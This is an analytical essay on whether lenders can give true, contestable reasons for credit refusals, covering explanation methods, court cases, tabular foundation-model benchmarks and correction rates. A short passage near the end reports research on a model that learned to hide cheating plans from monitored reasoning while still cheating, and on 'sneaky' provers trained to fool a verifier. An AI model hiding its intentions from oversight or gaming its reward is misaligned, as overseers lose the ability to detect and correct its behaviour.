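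In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) studied the internal mechanisms of the neural network TabPFN v2, and they believe they were the first to do so. They had it learn simple formulas, such as *z = a × b + c*, from examples. They trained small programs called probes to read particular quantities from the network's internal activity. The probes could recover the product *a × b* from the middle layers, which suggests that the network works out the product before adding *c*. They could also recover the final answer at layer 5, about three layers before the network converted it into an output.

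The results were less clear for the weights in a formula such as *z = αx + βy*, which are the closest thing in the study to points on a scorecard. When the researchers fitted the model separately to many datasets, the probes couldn't recover the weights in any common form. The probes did recover them when all the datasets were combined into one, but Gupta and colleagues suspect that the probes had only learned to recognize which dataset each example came from.

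This falls well short of explaining why a loan was refused. The formulas had two or three inputs and no noise, and a probe can find information that the network never uses. Research on language models has gone a little further. Arcuschin and colleagues cite evidence from Karvonen and Marks that the models' internal representations of race and gender cause some of their bias in hiring decisions. But finding one cause that researchers already suspected is much easier than listing the four most important causes of a particular refusal.

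### What a lender would have to show

In a footnote that has since been withdrawn, the CFPB said that lenders must be able to validate their explanations, but not how. To do this seriously, a lender would probably start by writing down what its reasons are supposed to mean, including the comparison group, before it refuses anyone. Someone could then test a claim such as "These factors raised your risk most compared with people who narrowly passed", whereas "These were the main factors" is too vague to test.

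The lender could then try its method on a model whose decisions it can already explain. For example, it could train an EBM on the same borrowers, treat it as opaque, and check whether the method finds the factors that contributed most to its decisions. A method that fails this test isn't fit to use, and one that passes may still do worse on a more complex model, as LIME came much closer to the best tools on simple models than on complex ones.

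So the lender would also have to test the model it uses on real refused applicants. It should change the factors named in each notice, together with any that normally change with them, and show that this affects the decision more than changing other factors would. It should also change factors the notice didn't mention, since an accurate list can still omit something that influenced the decision, such as the applicant's religion. An examiner would need access to the same model to repeat the tests. An examiner concerned mainly with racial bias could begin with the factors that best predict race, as Blattner and colleagues recommend for audits.

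Someone would still have to set a pass mark, and the FinRegLab results show that this could be awkward. If a regulator required the model to refuse at least 95 percent of the similar applicants in the first test, the best SHAP tools would pass on average for the complex models, which refused 96 percent. They would fail for the logistic regression, which refused 91 percent, even though it is the model whose reasons anyone can check by arithmetic.

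On this evidence, different kinds of model could probably support different claims.

| Model | What a lender could probably validate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard or EBM | each factor's contribution | choosing whom to compare the applicant with |
| Boosted trees with monotonic constraints and a few dozen factors | broad reasons, such as late payments | reasons that depend on a combination of factors |
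| Boosted trees or a neural network with hundreds of factors | some broad reasons, and the effect of a particular correction | four reasons may explain little of the decision |
| Language model that reads the whole application | the effect of changing a particular fact | almost anything in the text could have mattered |

A lender using either of the last two would struggle to prove that its notice gave the principal reasons, but it could still tell Aisha truthfully what the model would have decided at 31 percent. To do that, it has to keep her file and the exact version of the model that refused her. With a tabular foundation model, it also has to keep the past borrowers' records that it gave the model, because a different set could change the answer.

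## Whether readable reasons help people overturn wrong decisions

Suppose the bank has kept everything it needs and truthfully tells Aisha that her debt-to-income ratio was the main reason it refused her mortgage. To get the mortgage, she still needs someone at the bank to accept that the refusal was wrong and reverse it. Supporters of legible grounds tend to assume that a true, readable reason makes this much more likely.

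### What a surprising explanation proves

People often suspect that a decision is wrong because its explanation clashes with common sense. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records, and it refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so something is wrong with the tree. The researchers argue that this isn't enough to overturn the refusal, and rank the possible complaints from strongest to weakest.

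| Level | What the applicant can show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true facts put her above the lender's cutoff |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone whose facts are close to hers |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone whose facts are close to hers |

A refusal is wrongful if it is at either of the top two levels. The next table adapts one of their examples to show why explanations tend to reach only the bottom two. In it, a lender means to approve anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of repaying, but its model is very inaccurate.

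| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | refuse | refuse |
| 26% | 52% | approve | refuse |
| 60% | 80% | approve | approve |
| 90% | 20% | refuse | approve |

The applicant at 20 percent learns that the model would have approved her if her file had been slightly better. She objects that the model approved a similar applicant at 26 percent, and that the two of them should get the same answer. She is right, but the model should have refused them both.

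A backwards pattern doesn't prove that a decision is wrong either. Above 50 percent, this model's estimate falls as people's true chances rise. Applicants whose true chances are 60 and 90 percent would both find this by checking how the model responds to small changes in their files, yet the model is right about one of them and wrong about the other.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals, for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for a rule that is enough to settle the decision. Even when the applicant's intuition is correct, the clash shows only that the model is wrong about someone similar to her. Her intuition may also be wrong. A very high income, for example, sometimes goes with unstable self-employment, so a lender can have good reason to treat it as a risk.

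These limits have little to do with opacity. The Anchors example used a decision tree with only three levels, which anyone could read. It refused loans longer than 31 months to people with a certain checking-account status. An applicant could read that rule in full and object that people with good savings should be an exception, but she still wouldn't have shown that the rule was wrong about her.

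Seeing the whole model gives some people a better argument. The applicant at 90 percent could point out that the bank approves people who are worse than she is on everything it measures. If the bank stands by those approvals, it has to accept that refusing her was wrong.

Weaker evidence may also be enough to get a decision reviewed. Huang and Grote require only enough information to start a review, and a backwards pattern close to the applicant's own file probably meets that standard. Freiesleben and colleagues ask instead what would oblige the lender to change its decision.

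### Wrong figures and overlooked facts

Freiesleben and colleagues think certain kinds of evidence should reverse a decision, and the hardest for a lender to dismiss is proof that a figure was wrong. If Aisha proves that her ratio is 31 percent, and the model approves her at 31 percent, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data held about them and test the model on other inputs. A published scorecard would let Aisha test the model but not see the data the bank holds about her.

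It is harder to contest a decision using facts the model didn't consider. For example, a student flagged for cheating by software might produce her drafts and the document's version history. If the model has never used such evidence, nobody can rerun it to see how the drafts would change the result, so she has to persuade a person.

A readable model helps because she can see that it did not use her drafts. It also helps the person she is trying to persuade. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes a judge who wants to give a defendant credit for joining a drug treatment program. If the judge doesn't know how many points the defendant got for age or criminal record, the judge can't easily tell how far the program should lower the score.

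Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that considering more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the lender makes the best possible use of them. But the proof works only if the lender's cutoff for approval is a 50 percent chance of repayment. Suppose a lender requires a 90 percent chance, and 1,000 applicants each have a 92 percent chance. It approves them all, and 80 default. A new fact then divides the applicants into 500 people at 96 percent and 500 at 88 percent. The lender now refuses the second group, so defaults fall to 20, but it wrongly refuses 440 people who would have repaid, and its total mistakes rise from 80 to 460.

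The lender is still better off. A 90 percent cutoff implies that it considers a default nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so its weighted total of errors falls from 720 to 620. The principle gives a lender a reason to consider new evidence, but it doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful refusals. However, applicants usually volunteer facts that favor them, and a lender that ignores those facts may be losing good customers.

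### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues also want lenders to tell applicants how much equally good models disagree about them. They prove that

*chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the share that would approve her and the share that would refuse her*

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 near-equal models would approve Aisha and 70 would refuse her. At least 30 of the models are wrong about her, because the 70 are wrong if she is above the bank's cutoff and the 30 are wrong if she is below it.

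The bank has already picked its model, and that model refused her, so the refusal is wrong only if she is above the cutoff. The chance of that need not be 30 percent just because 30 percent of the models would approve her. Suppose one in ten applicants who split the models 30 to 70 are above the cutoff. The refusal then has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, although a randomly drawn model would be wrong about such applicants 34 percent of the time (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 30).

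I think a 30 to 70 split is a good reason to review a refusal, but a weak reason to reverse it. A bank that reversed every such refusal would approve anyone whom 30 models in 100 approve, which is a more lenient policy. If every model scores Aisha close to the cutoff, she is a borderline case. But if some score her far above it and others far below, the bank knows little about people like her and should probably gather more facts.

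A lender could also understate the disagreement by training only a few models. With two models drawn from the same pool, there is a 42 percent chance that they disagree about Aisha. If they disagree, the estimate is 50 percent, and if they agree, it is zero. The average estimate is therefore 21 percent, below the true 30 percent.

The result also assumes that her file is correct. If the file wrongly lists 48 percent, all 100 models might refuse her, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that her case was clear.

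All of this applies to readable models too. A bank that could use only scorecards would still have many good ones to choose from, and publishing the one it chose wouldn't tell Aisha what the others would have decided. To find out, she would need the bank to train and test the alternatives, which costs money. Freiesleben and colleagues think EU law arguably gives people a right to this information already, as part of the right to an explanation.

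### Knowing what to ask

Huang and Grote start from what can go wrong with a decision and ask whether a counterfactual would reveal it. They are fairly pessimistic.

For a simple data error like Aisha's, a counterfactual helps only if it names her ratio and gives a threshold above 31 percent, which would show her that she already qualified. The bank would do better to show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

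Discrimination is harder to detect. Huang and Grote discuss a lawsuit over Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. The lawsuit challenged an algorithm that used personality tests, on the grounds that the tests were irrelevant to the low-skilled service jobs he wanted and screened out people with certain mental illnesses. To detect discrimination, Behm would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and to show that his illness lowered the result but didn't affect his work.

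Some discrimination shows up only when two or more characteristics are changed together. A model might reject an applicant who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. If there are three characteristics that an employer may not consider, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. This can happen even with a simple scorecard. Suppose the applicant is 1.5 points short, and being white and being a man would each add one point. She would pass only if both were changed. If the scorecard were published, she could at least see that it gives points for race and sex without having to test any combinations, though a permitted factor could still act as a proxy for race.

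A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. A readable model would show him that his diet counted against him, but he would need to know a fair amount of medicine to see why this is a mistake.

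One proposal would let people put their own questions to the model, such as "Would you have hired me with a better personality test?" This would make it harder for an employer to pick only the explanations that suit it. The number of questions would need a limit, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers would help people decide which questions to ask.

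With a published scorecard, Behm could try as many changes as he liked at home. This is an advantage of interpretable models, although he might still need the case worker to tell him that the personality test was worth looking at.

### Experiments with readable models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people are better at catching a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in a single New York neighborhood with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, which had either two factors or eight, and the rest saw the same predictions without a formula.

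People who saw the two-factor formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, which is what Aisha needs to do to work out what would happen at 31 percent. People who saw the eight-factor formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. A formula simple enough to print may therefore still be too hard to use, although these were quick guesses, and an applicant with a calculator and more time would probably do better.

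The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices divided by ten, so New York's unusual prices weren't the cause.

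The later experiments suggest that people had too much to look at. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the mistake better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and seeing the formula was essentially no longer a disadvantage for them.

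These participants were more like a loan officer reviewing a stranger's file than like Aisha, who knows her own finances and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. The experiments also tested a flaw in the formula, and participants had no wrong figure to find. I take the experiments mainly as a warning about reviewers. A bank could have its reviewers form their own opinion before they see the model's output, and could flag unusual files for them.

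A 2023 paper by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues is somewhat more encouraging. In five studies, people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. They followed wrong advice less often when the explanation was easier to use and when they could earn more money by being right. Someone contesting a mortgage refusal has far more at stake than most people in experiments, so they may check the reasons more carefully.

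### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

In July 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had spent 26 years in prison for his part in a fatal armed robbery at age 16. According to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), the board cited his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. But he had had no disciplinary infractions in ten years.

Rodríguez found the problem on his form. The evaluator had ticked yes to Question 19, on whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". But Rodríguez didn't know how much that answer counted, because the company that sells COMPAS keeps the weights secret.

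Rodríguez got around this by asking other prisoners to show him their results. One man's answers matched his on everything except question 19. Another man's answer to that question was changed from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This was good evidence that the answer had a large effect on the score, though it didn't prove exactly what Rodríguez's own score would have been.

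He sent a written complaint, and in September the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in a letter that the answer should be changed, but nobody changed it. He filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went back to the board with the same score. The board eventually granted him parole anyway, and he left prison in mid-May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

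The New York Times says he couldn't explain the error's effect or persuade anyone to correct it because the weights were secret. The fuller account in Washington Monthly only partly supports this. With a published points table, he wouldn't have had to investigate the weights himself, and his case would have been stronger. But he had already convinced the coordinator, and he still had no one who would fill in the form again.

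The obstacle was also secrecy, not complexity, so a ban on neural networks would not have helped Rodríguez. The company suggested to Rudin and colleagues that the model may be simple logistic regression, and told them that agencies using its tools have full access to the scoring process. The person being scored doesn't get that access.

Readable scores can contain errors too. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) mentions a case in which a mistake in a transparent scoring system led to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail. He had no reason to contest a score that was too low. Letting people contest decisions catches only the mistakes that hurt them, so someone else has to look for the rest.

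### The Houston teachers

Teachers in Houston had less information to work with than Rodríguez did. Their school district rated them with EVAAS, software that estimates how much each teacher improves students' test results. Courthouse News reports that soon after adopting it in 2012, the district announced a goal of firing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The vendor, SAS Institute, treated its algorithms as trade secrets and wouldn't show them to the teachers or even to the district.

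According to the legal research site Midpage, teachers received summary reports and lists of the students linked to them, but not the algorithms or the full comparative data. A teacher could therefore notice that a student on her list had never been in her class, but she couldn't recalculate her score. Even with the formula, she would have needed data about other teachers' students, because the scores compare teachers with one another.

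The teachers' union sued, arguing that the district had denied its members due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the use of private algorithms to fire teachers as a new question for courts in its circuit. The judge refused to dismiss the due process claim. In a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he pointed out that a score could be wrong for many reasons, including data-entry mistakes.

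The district then settled. The AFT, a national teachers' union, says the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores, set up a panel that includes teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

The teachers got this result without having to prove that any particular score was wrong. They argued that nobody could check the scores, and a public employer can't easily fire people based on scores that can't be checked. The judge thought the remedy for an unfair secret algorithm was to stop using it for such decisions, not to make SAS publish it. The case shows that a right to legible grounds can be powerful even if nobody ever reads the grounds. But Aisha couldn't bring the same claim, because due process restricts governments and her bank is a private company.

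### Correcting a credit report

Disputes over credit reports give a better idea of how often ordinary people succeed. In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their credit reports with help from trained staff and dispute any mistakes with the credit bureaus. The table gives the approximate results.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 participants |
|---|---|
| Found a possible mistake that could affect their score | 260 |
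| Got a correction after a dispute | 210 |
| Saw their score change | 130 |
| Saw it change by more than 25 points | 50 |

Most people who disputed their credit reports got at least part of what they asked for, even though the scoring companies keep their formulas secret. They could see the data in their reports, and the law required the credit bureaus to investigate. Knowing the formula would still have saved some people trouble, because many of the corrections did not change their scores.

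People who have just received an adverse action notice are likely to do worse, because they have to order the report, read it without a trained helper and recognize the mistake. If they get it corrected, they still have to apply somewhere else or persuade the lender to look again. A credit report also can't show a typing error at the bank or a rule that counts against nurses.

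## Whether the cost of legibility grows as opaque models improve

Publishing the rule would help the nurse, but a bank that uses only readable rules may also make extra mistakes, and the number of those mistakes can change over time. Scorecards work much as they did decades ago, while the best opaque models of late 2026 did not exist in the middle of 2025. A restriction that does applicants little harm today could do much more if the gap in accuracy keeps widening.

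### Models that arrive already trained

Tabular foundation models are the most obvious reason to expect a wider gap. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at Bairong, a Beijing company that sells credit-risk software to lenders. Their training program creates each dataset by generating rows from a random network of causes and effects. It hides some of the answers, and the model learns to predict them. After training on about 35 million of these synthetic datasets, the model can make predictions from a bank's real records.

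At the start of 2025, the best-known family of these models, TabPFN, could handle about 10,000 rows and 500 columns. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September 2026 release can handle a million rows and 6,000 columns. Zhao and Cochran's dataset, which covers 424,546 borrowers and nearly 2,000 factors from their bank accounts, far exceeds the old limits but fits within the new ones.

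These models may do less well on credit, though. The program that generates their synthetic training data discards datasets whose answers are too hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues warn that their model may therefore do worse on noisy real data with a weak signal. Loan repayment data is a good example.

### The trend on TabArena

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a public benchmark for models that predict from tables. They reviewed 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51, discarding duplicates, artificial data and tasks that nobody would use a table for today. Researchers keep submitting new models, so the leaderboard gives a rough idea of how fast the field is improving. The table below compares the first results, from June 2025, with the October 2026 leaderboard in Cheng and colleagues' report.

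| | Elo, 2025 | Elo, 2026 | Improvability, 2025 | Improvability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated model | 1569 | 1957 | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Best EBM entry | 1292 | 1254 | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| Best linear entry | 919 | 988 | 30.6% | 33.8% |

The highest-rated model was a neural network in 2025 and a foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, in 2026.

Elo ratings come from chess. One model beats another on a dataset if its error is lower, and the ratings are set so that

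*expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))*

A lead of 400 points means winning about ten times out of eleven. In 2025 the EBM trailed the leader by 277 points, so it should beat the leader on about nine of the 51 datasets. By October 2026 it trailed by 703 points, which implies about one win.

Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so this apparent collapse doesn't show how much worse the EBM performs. A model that beat the EBM very slightly on every dataset would have an enormous Elo lead. Cheng and colleagues' separate tables show how misleading Elo can be. On regression tasks, such as predicting a price, the EBM trails the top model by 1,245 points, about twice its deficit of 627 on classification tasks, such as predicting default. But by improvability, the other measure, it does better on regression (16.4 percent) than on classification (22.1 percent).

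Improvability does take the size of the difference into account:

*improvability = (the model's error − the lowest error of any model) ÷ the model's error*

For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena defines the error as 1 minus the AUC. An improvability of 20 percent means that switching to the best model for a dataset would remove a fifth of the error. The leaderboard averages improvability over all 51 datasets. The problem is that a small difference in AUC produces a high improvability when little error is left, as happened with two datasets in the 2025 results.

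| Dataset | Best AUC | EBM's AUC | Gap | EBM's improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers' satisfaction | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.009 | 64% |
| German consumer credit | 0.796 | 0.787 | 0.009 | 4% |

Prior Labs ran into the same problem when it compared TabPFN-3.5 with a rival. Most of the difference in improvability came from two datasets, one of them on Polish company bankruptcies, where the AUC was already above 0.997.

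The rise in the EBM's improvability from 14.4 to 20.6 percent is still probably the best single sign that the cost of legibility is growing. If the EBM didn't change, the lowest errors fell by about 7 percent in sixteen months, enough to raise a best AUC of 0.80 to about 0.81. This estimate may be slightly too high, because the leaderboard grew from 44 entries to 99, and the best result among more entries is more likely to be partly due to luck.

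### The same comparison on credit data

Four of the 51 datasets are about people's credit. The table gives the AUC of the 2025 models on each of these four, because averages over datasets such as airline surveys and house prices are weak evidence about lending.

| Dataset | People | Best model | XGBoost | EBM | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.841 |
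| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 0.788 | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.745 |
| FICO's home-equity loans | 10,459 | 0.801 | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
| German consumer credit | 1,000 | 0.796 | 0.793 | 0.787 | 0.780 |

On the three larger datasets, the EBM was within 0.004 of the best model, and on the home-equity loans it was slightly ahead of XGBoost. The German dataset is so small that its scores vary by about 0.02 from one test to the next. These EBM scores come from combining several tuned versions, which might be harder to read than one. But the EBM with default settings was never more than 0.001 worse, so a bank could use that instead.

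Zhao and Cochran found a gap of 0.018 between XGBoost and traditional scorecards, but didn't test how much an EBM would narrow it. On the three larger TabArena datasets, switching from a linear model to an EBM closed roughly nine-tenths of the gap to the best model. An EBM would probably close a smaller share of Zhao and Cochran's gap, because their scorecards were well prepared, while TabArena's linear models used the columns largely as they came. But if an EBM did reduce the gap to 0.002, and wrongful refusals fell in proportion, a cautious lender's 2,500 extra wrongful refusals per 100,000 applicants would fall to about 300.

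Changes on credit data after 2025 are harder to assess because Cheng and colleagues' tables average over all the datasets. The older results give some reason to expect little change. On Give Me Some Credit, seven quite different opaque models scored either 0.866 or 0.867, so they may all have been using nearly all the information about default in the dataset's ten factors.

EBMs do much worse where combinations of factors matter. One TabArena task is to predict whether drivers will accept a coupon, which presumably depends on combinations such as who is in the car and what kind of place the coupon is for. The EBM had an AUC of 0.807 on this dataset, and the best model had 0.852. An EBM can include some pairs of factors, but not every combination.

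Another example uses medical data on 1,014 pregnant women at three levels of risk. On a measure that penalizes confident wrong predictions, where lower is better, the EBM scored 0.557 and the best model 0.405. If that gap held in a real clinic, requiring legibility would make predictions much worse. But a simple method that looks up the most similar past patients also beat the EBM, scoring 0.490, so the dataset may contain many near-duplicates, which would make it a poor guide to how models would do on new patients.

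TabArena also splits its data at random, whereas a lender has to learn from past borrowers and predict future ones, perhaps in a different economy. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, includes datasets where the test cases come later in time than the training cases. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned neural networks did better than TabPFN-3.5 on these datasets, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals when the largest datasets were left out. The new models' lead is therefore least certain on the tests that most resemble lending.

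### Information that a scorecard can't use

On TabArena, every model sees the same columns. The gap could grow much faster if opaque models used information that readable ones can't.

Before a scorecard can use a year of bank transactions, someone has to summarize them as factors such as the number of overdrafts. Zhao and Cochran did this, and XGBoost's lead on bank accounts was about the same as on credit bureau files. A model that works directly from the transaction records might find patterns that nobody thought to count. Prior Labs tested a version of TabPFN on 21 tasks in which the information is spread over several linked tables. It beat the best competitor that wasn't a foundation model in 71 percent of comparisons, though this figure too leaves out the size of the wins.

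Whether text can be made legible depends on how a lender turns it into numbers. One method gives each word its own column, with more weight for rare words. An EBM could then have a term for "nurse" in the job title, and an applicant could read it and object. The other method uses a language model to turn a passage into a few hundred numbers that capture its meaning. MulTaBench, a benchmark of 40 datasets that combine ordinary columns with text or pictures, compresses those few hundred numbers to 30 for models that can't take text as input.

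An EBM could learn one curve for each of the 30 numbers, and the sum of those curves would exactly match its decision. But a notice telling Aisha that component 17 of her covering letter was too low would be useless to her and to the bank's own reviewers. A model can therefore be interpretable in form without having legible grounds. Text also raises a legal problem, because names and addresses can reveal a person's ethnicity, and a model that works from the text might pick this up even if nobody entered it as a factor.

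Medicine already uses systems that depend on images. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. A scorecard could use the photographs only if someone first measured the signs of damage in them. The patient still has a good way to contest the result, because an eye doctor can examine the same photographs or the patient's eye.

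General reasoning may be the hardest thing for a scorecard to replace. Suppose an applicant writes that she missed three payments while she was in the hospital and has since caught up. A scorecard would count the missed payments, while a language model could take her explanation into account. Keeping language models out of lending altogether would therefore hurt people in unusual situations, whom simple rules already serve worst.

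A bank could get part of this benefit without letting the language model decide. The model could extract a fact from the letter, such as "missed payments during a hospital stay". The bank would show this to the applicant, who could correct any misreading before it was entered into a scorecard with published points. This works only for facts the bank anticipated when it drew up the scorecard, so the bank would lose some of the advantage of reading the whole letter.

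### Training for right answers alone

An OpenAI experiment from 2024 suggests that the reasoning language models write out doesn't automatically get clearer as the models improve. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models to solve grade-school math problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose but its written solutions became harder to follow. People who checked these solutions under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did on solutions from less heavily trained models.

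The researchers then tried to train for clarity as well. They added a much weaker model, the verifier, which judged whether a solution was correct. The main model, the prover, was rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The researchers retrained the verifier after each round to make it harder to fool.

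As training went on, people got better at checking the helpful solutions, even though only the small verifier had checked solutions during training. But they got worse at catching the sneaky ones. The helpful prover also gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone, a loss that researchers call a legibility tax. The experiment used small problems and models that are now old, so the size of the tax today is unknown.

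A later proposal tries to avoid losing accuracy for the sake of legibility by using two models. One finds the answer, and the other learns to rewrite the solution so that a weaker checker can follow it. This works for proofs, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a rewritten account of a loan refusal would be a post-hoc explanation, and the bank would again have to show that it matched the real reasons.

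Training a model directly on its written reasoning can also backfire. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave out the plan and often cheated anyway. Similarly, a lender that trained its model until the stated reasons looked respectable might end up with a model that still used improper reasons but no longer stated them.

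The math experiment is also a loose guide to lending because the answer to a math problem follows from the question, so a reader can check each step, while nothing in Aisha's file proves whether she will repay. Training for checkable reasoning would probably help more with decisions that apply written rules to known facts, such as whether someone qualifies for a housing benefit. A claimant could then point to the step that misapplied the rule.

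### Using strong models to build readable ones

Better opaque models can also make readable ones more accurate. In April 2026, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, used TabPFN to decide which combinations of factors an EBM should include. (One of the authors is Rich Caruana, who worked on the pneumonia records.)

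An EBM with 30 factors has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples, far too many for anyone to read. The usual way to choose among them is to consider only pairs and add the ones that most reduce the remaining error. Jia and colleagues instead fit TabPFN to the data. For each person in the dataset, they hide different sets of facts about that person, up to 500 times, and record how the prediction changes to find which facts matter in combination. They then count how often each combination comes up across the dataset and add the most frequent ones to the EBM as extra terms.

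They tested the method on 79 small datasets from three public collections. They compared nine ways of choosing combinations, ranking each by the accuracy of the resulting models. On regression tasks, their method had an average rank of 3.5, and the usual method 4.6. They also ranked six models on the regression datasets from one collection. TabPFN had an average rank of 1.6, the EBM with four of the chosen combinations 2.3, and XGBoost 3.3.

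These ranks don't show how large the differences were. Every dataset also had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten factors, so the results may not carry over to a bank. But the approach has an important advantage for someone contesting a decision, because the foundation model only suggests which terms to include and the EBM makes the decision. If the method misreads TabPFN, the EBM may be less accurate, but the account of how it reached its decision is still exactly true. An applicant could look up the term for a pair of factors, as with any EBM, but a combination of three would be harder to read because it needs a set of charts.

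AI systems can also search for readable rules directly. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to rewrite code repeatedly and keeps the versions that do best on an automatic test. One result was a short rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centers. Google chose it over a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

A bank could use the same kind of search to build a scorecard. An AI agent would propose a factor, such as the number of months since the last late payment, then refit the scorecard, test it and try again. Such preparation mattered more than the choice of model on the FICO data, but it takes analysts' time. If agents can do it cheaply, better AI would reduce the cost of legibility. The scorecard would give an applicant real grounds to dispute, whether a person or a machine had written it.

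A large search can make a scorecard look more accurate than it is, however. Suppose the random error in a measured AUC is 0.005 and the agent tries 1,000 equally good scorecards. If their errors are independent, the scorecard with the highest measured AUC will look about 0.016 better than it is, which is nearly as large as the gap that Zhao and Cochran found. The bank would have to keep some borrowers' records away from the agent for a final test. Someone should also check the chosen scorecard for factors that stand in for race, because an agent that optimizes only for accuracy would not try to avoid them.

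### Predictions as averages of past cases

Some foundation models already produce their predictions in a form that looks legible. When it predicts categories, such as repaid or defaulted, the model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) calculates

*risk of default = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ*

where *y* is 1 for each past borrower who defaulted and 0 for each who repaid, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose only four past borrowers count in Aisha's case, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second one defaulted. Her predicted risk would be 30 percent. A bank could give her a perfectly accurate reason, which is that the borrowers the model considered most similar to her defaulted too often.

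Aisha would ask why the model rated them as similar, and she couldn't tell from the formula. The network's many earlier layers produce a long list of numbers to represent each person, and the weights come from comparing those lists. Two borrowers could have similar numbers without having anything obvious in common. With a million past borrowers, the weight might also be spread over thousands of people, and the bank can't show Aisha its other customers' files.

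The list would be more useful to a reviewer at the bank, who could look up the 20 past borrowers with the largest weights. If they all had debt-to-income ratios near 48 percent and Aisha's payslips showed 31 percent, the discrepancy would probably be enough to start a review. To reverse the decision, the bank would still have to correct the figure and rerun the model, as with any other opaque model. So this form of prediction helps a reviewer find questions to ask, but it doesn't give the applicant a rule she can apply herself.

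### A break-even test

How much accuracy is worth giving up for legibility depends partly on how many mistakes people manage to get corrected. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the tradeoff.

Let *e* be the share of applicants whom a lender wrongly refuses, and *r* the share of those refusals that it reverses after a challenge. The letters L and O stand for the legible and the opaque model. Counting only wrongful refusals that are never corrected, the legible model is better if

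*e_L × (1 − r_L) < e_O × (1 − r_O)*

Suppose a lender's legible model wrongly refuses 9 percent of applicants, and the lender corrects 15 percent of these mistakes. An opaque model wrongly refuses 8 percent, but people can rarely tell what went wrong, so the lender corrects only 2 percent of its mistakes. After corrections, the legible model leaves slightly fewer applicants wrongly refused, 7.65 percent compared with 7.84 percent.

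If the opaque model improves and nothing else changes, the share of mistakes that the lender has to correct under the legible model rises quickly.

| Wrongful refusals by the opaque model | Correction rate the legible model needs |
|---|---|
| 8% | 13% |
| 7% | 24% |
| 6% | 35% |
| 5% | 46% |

A correction rate of 35 percent would be hard to reach. Even if half of all challenges succeeded, 70 percent of wrongly refused applicants would have to challenge the decision. People in the FTC's study of credit reports did well, but they had help from trained people. Many wrongful refusals also can't be corrected by anyone, because the applicant's file is accurate and her risk did look high, even though she would have repaid.

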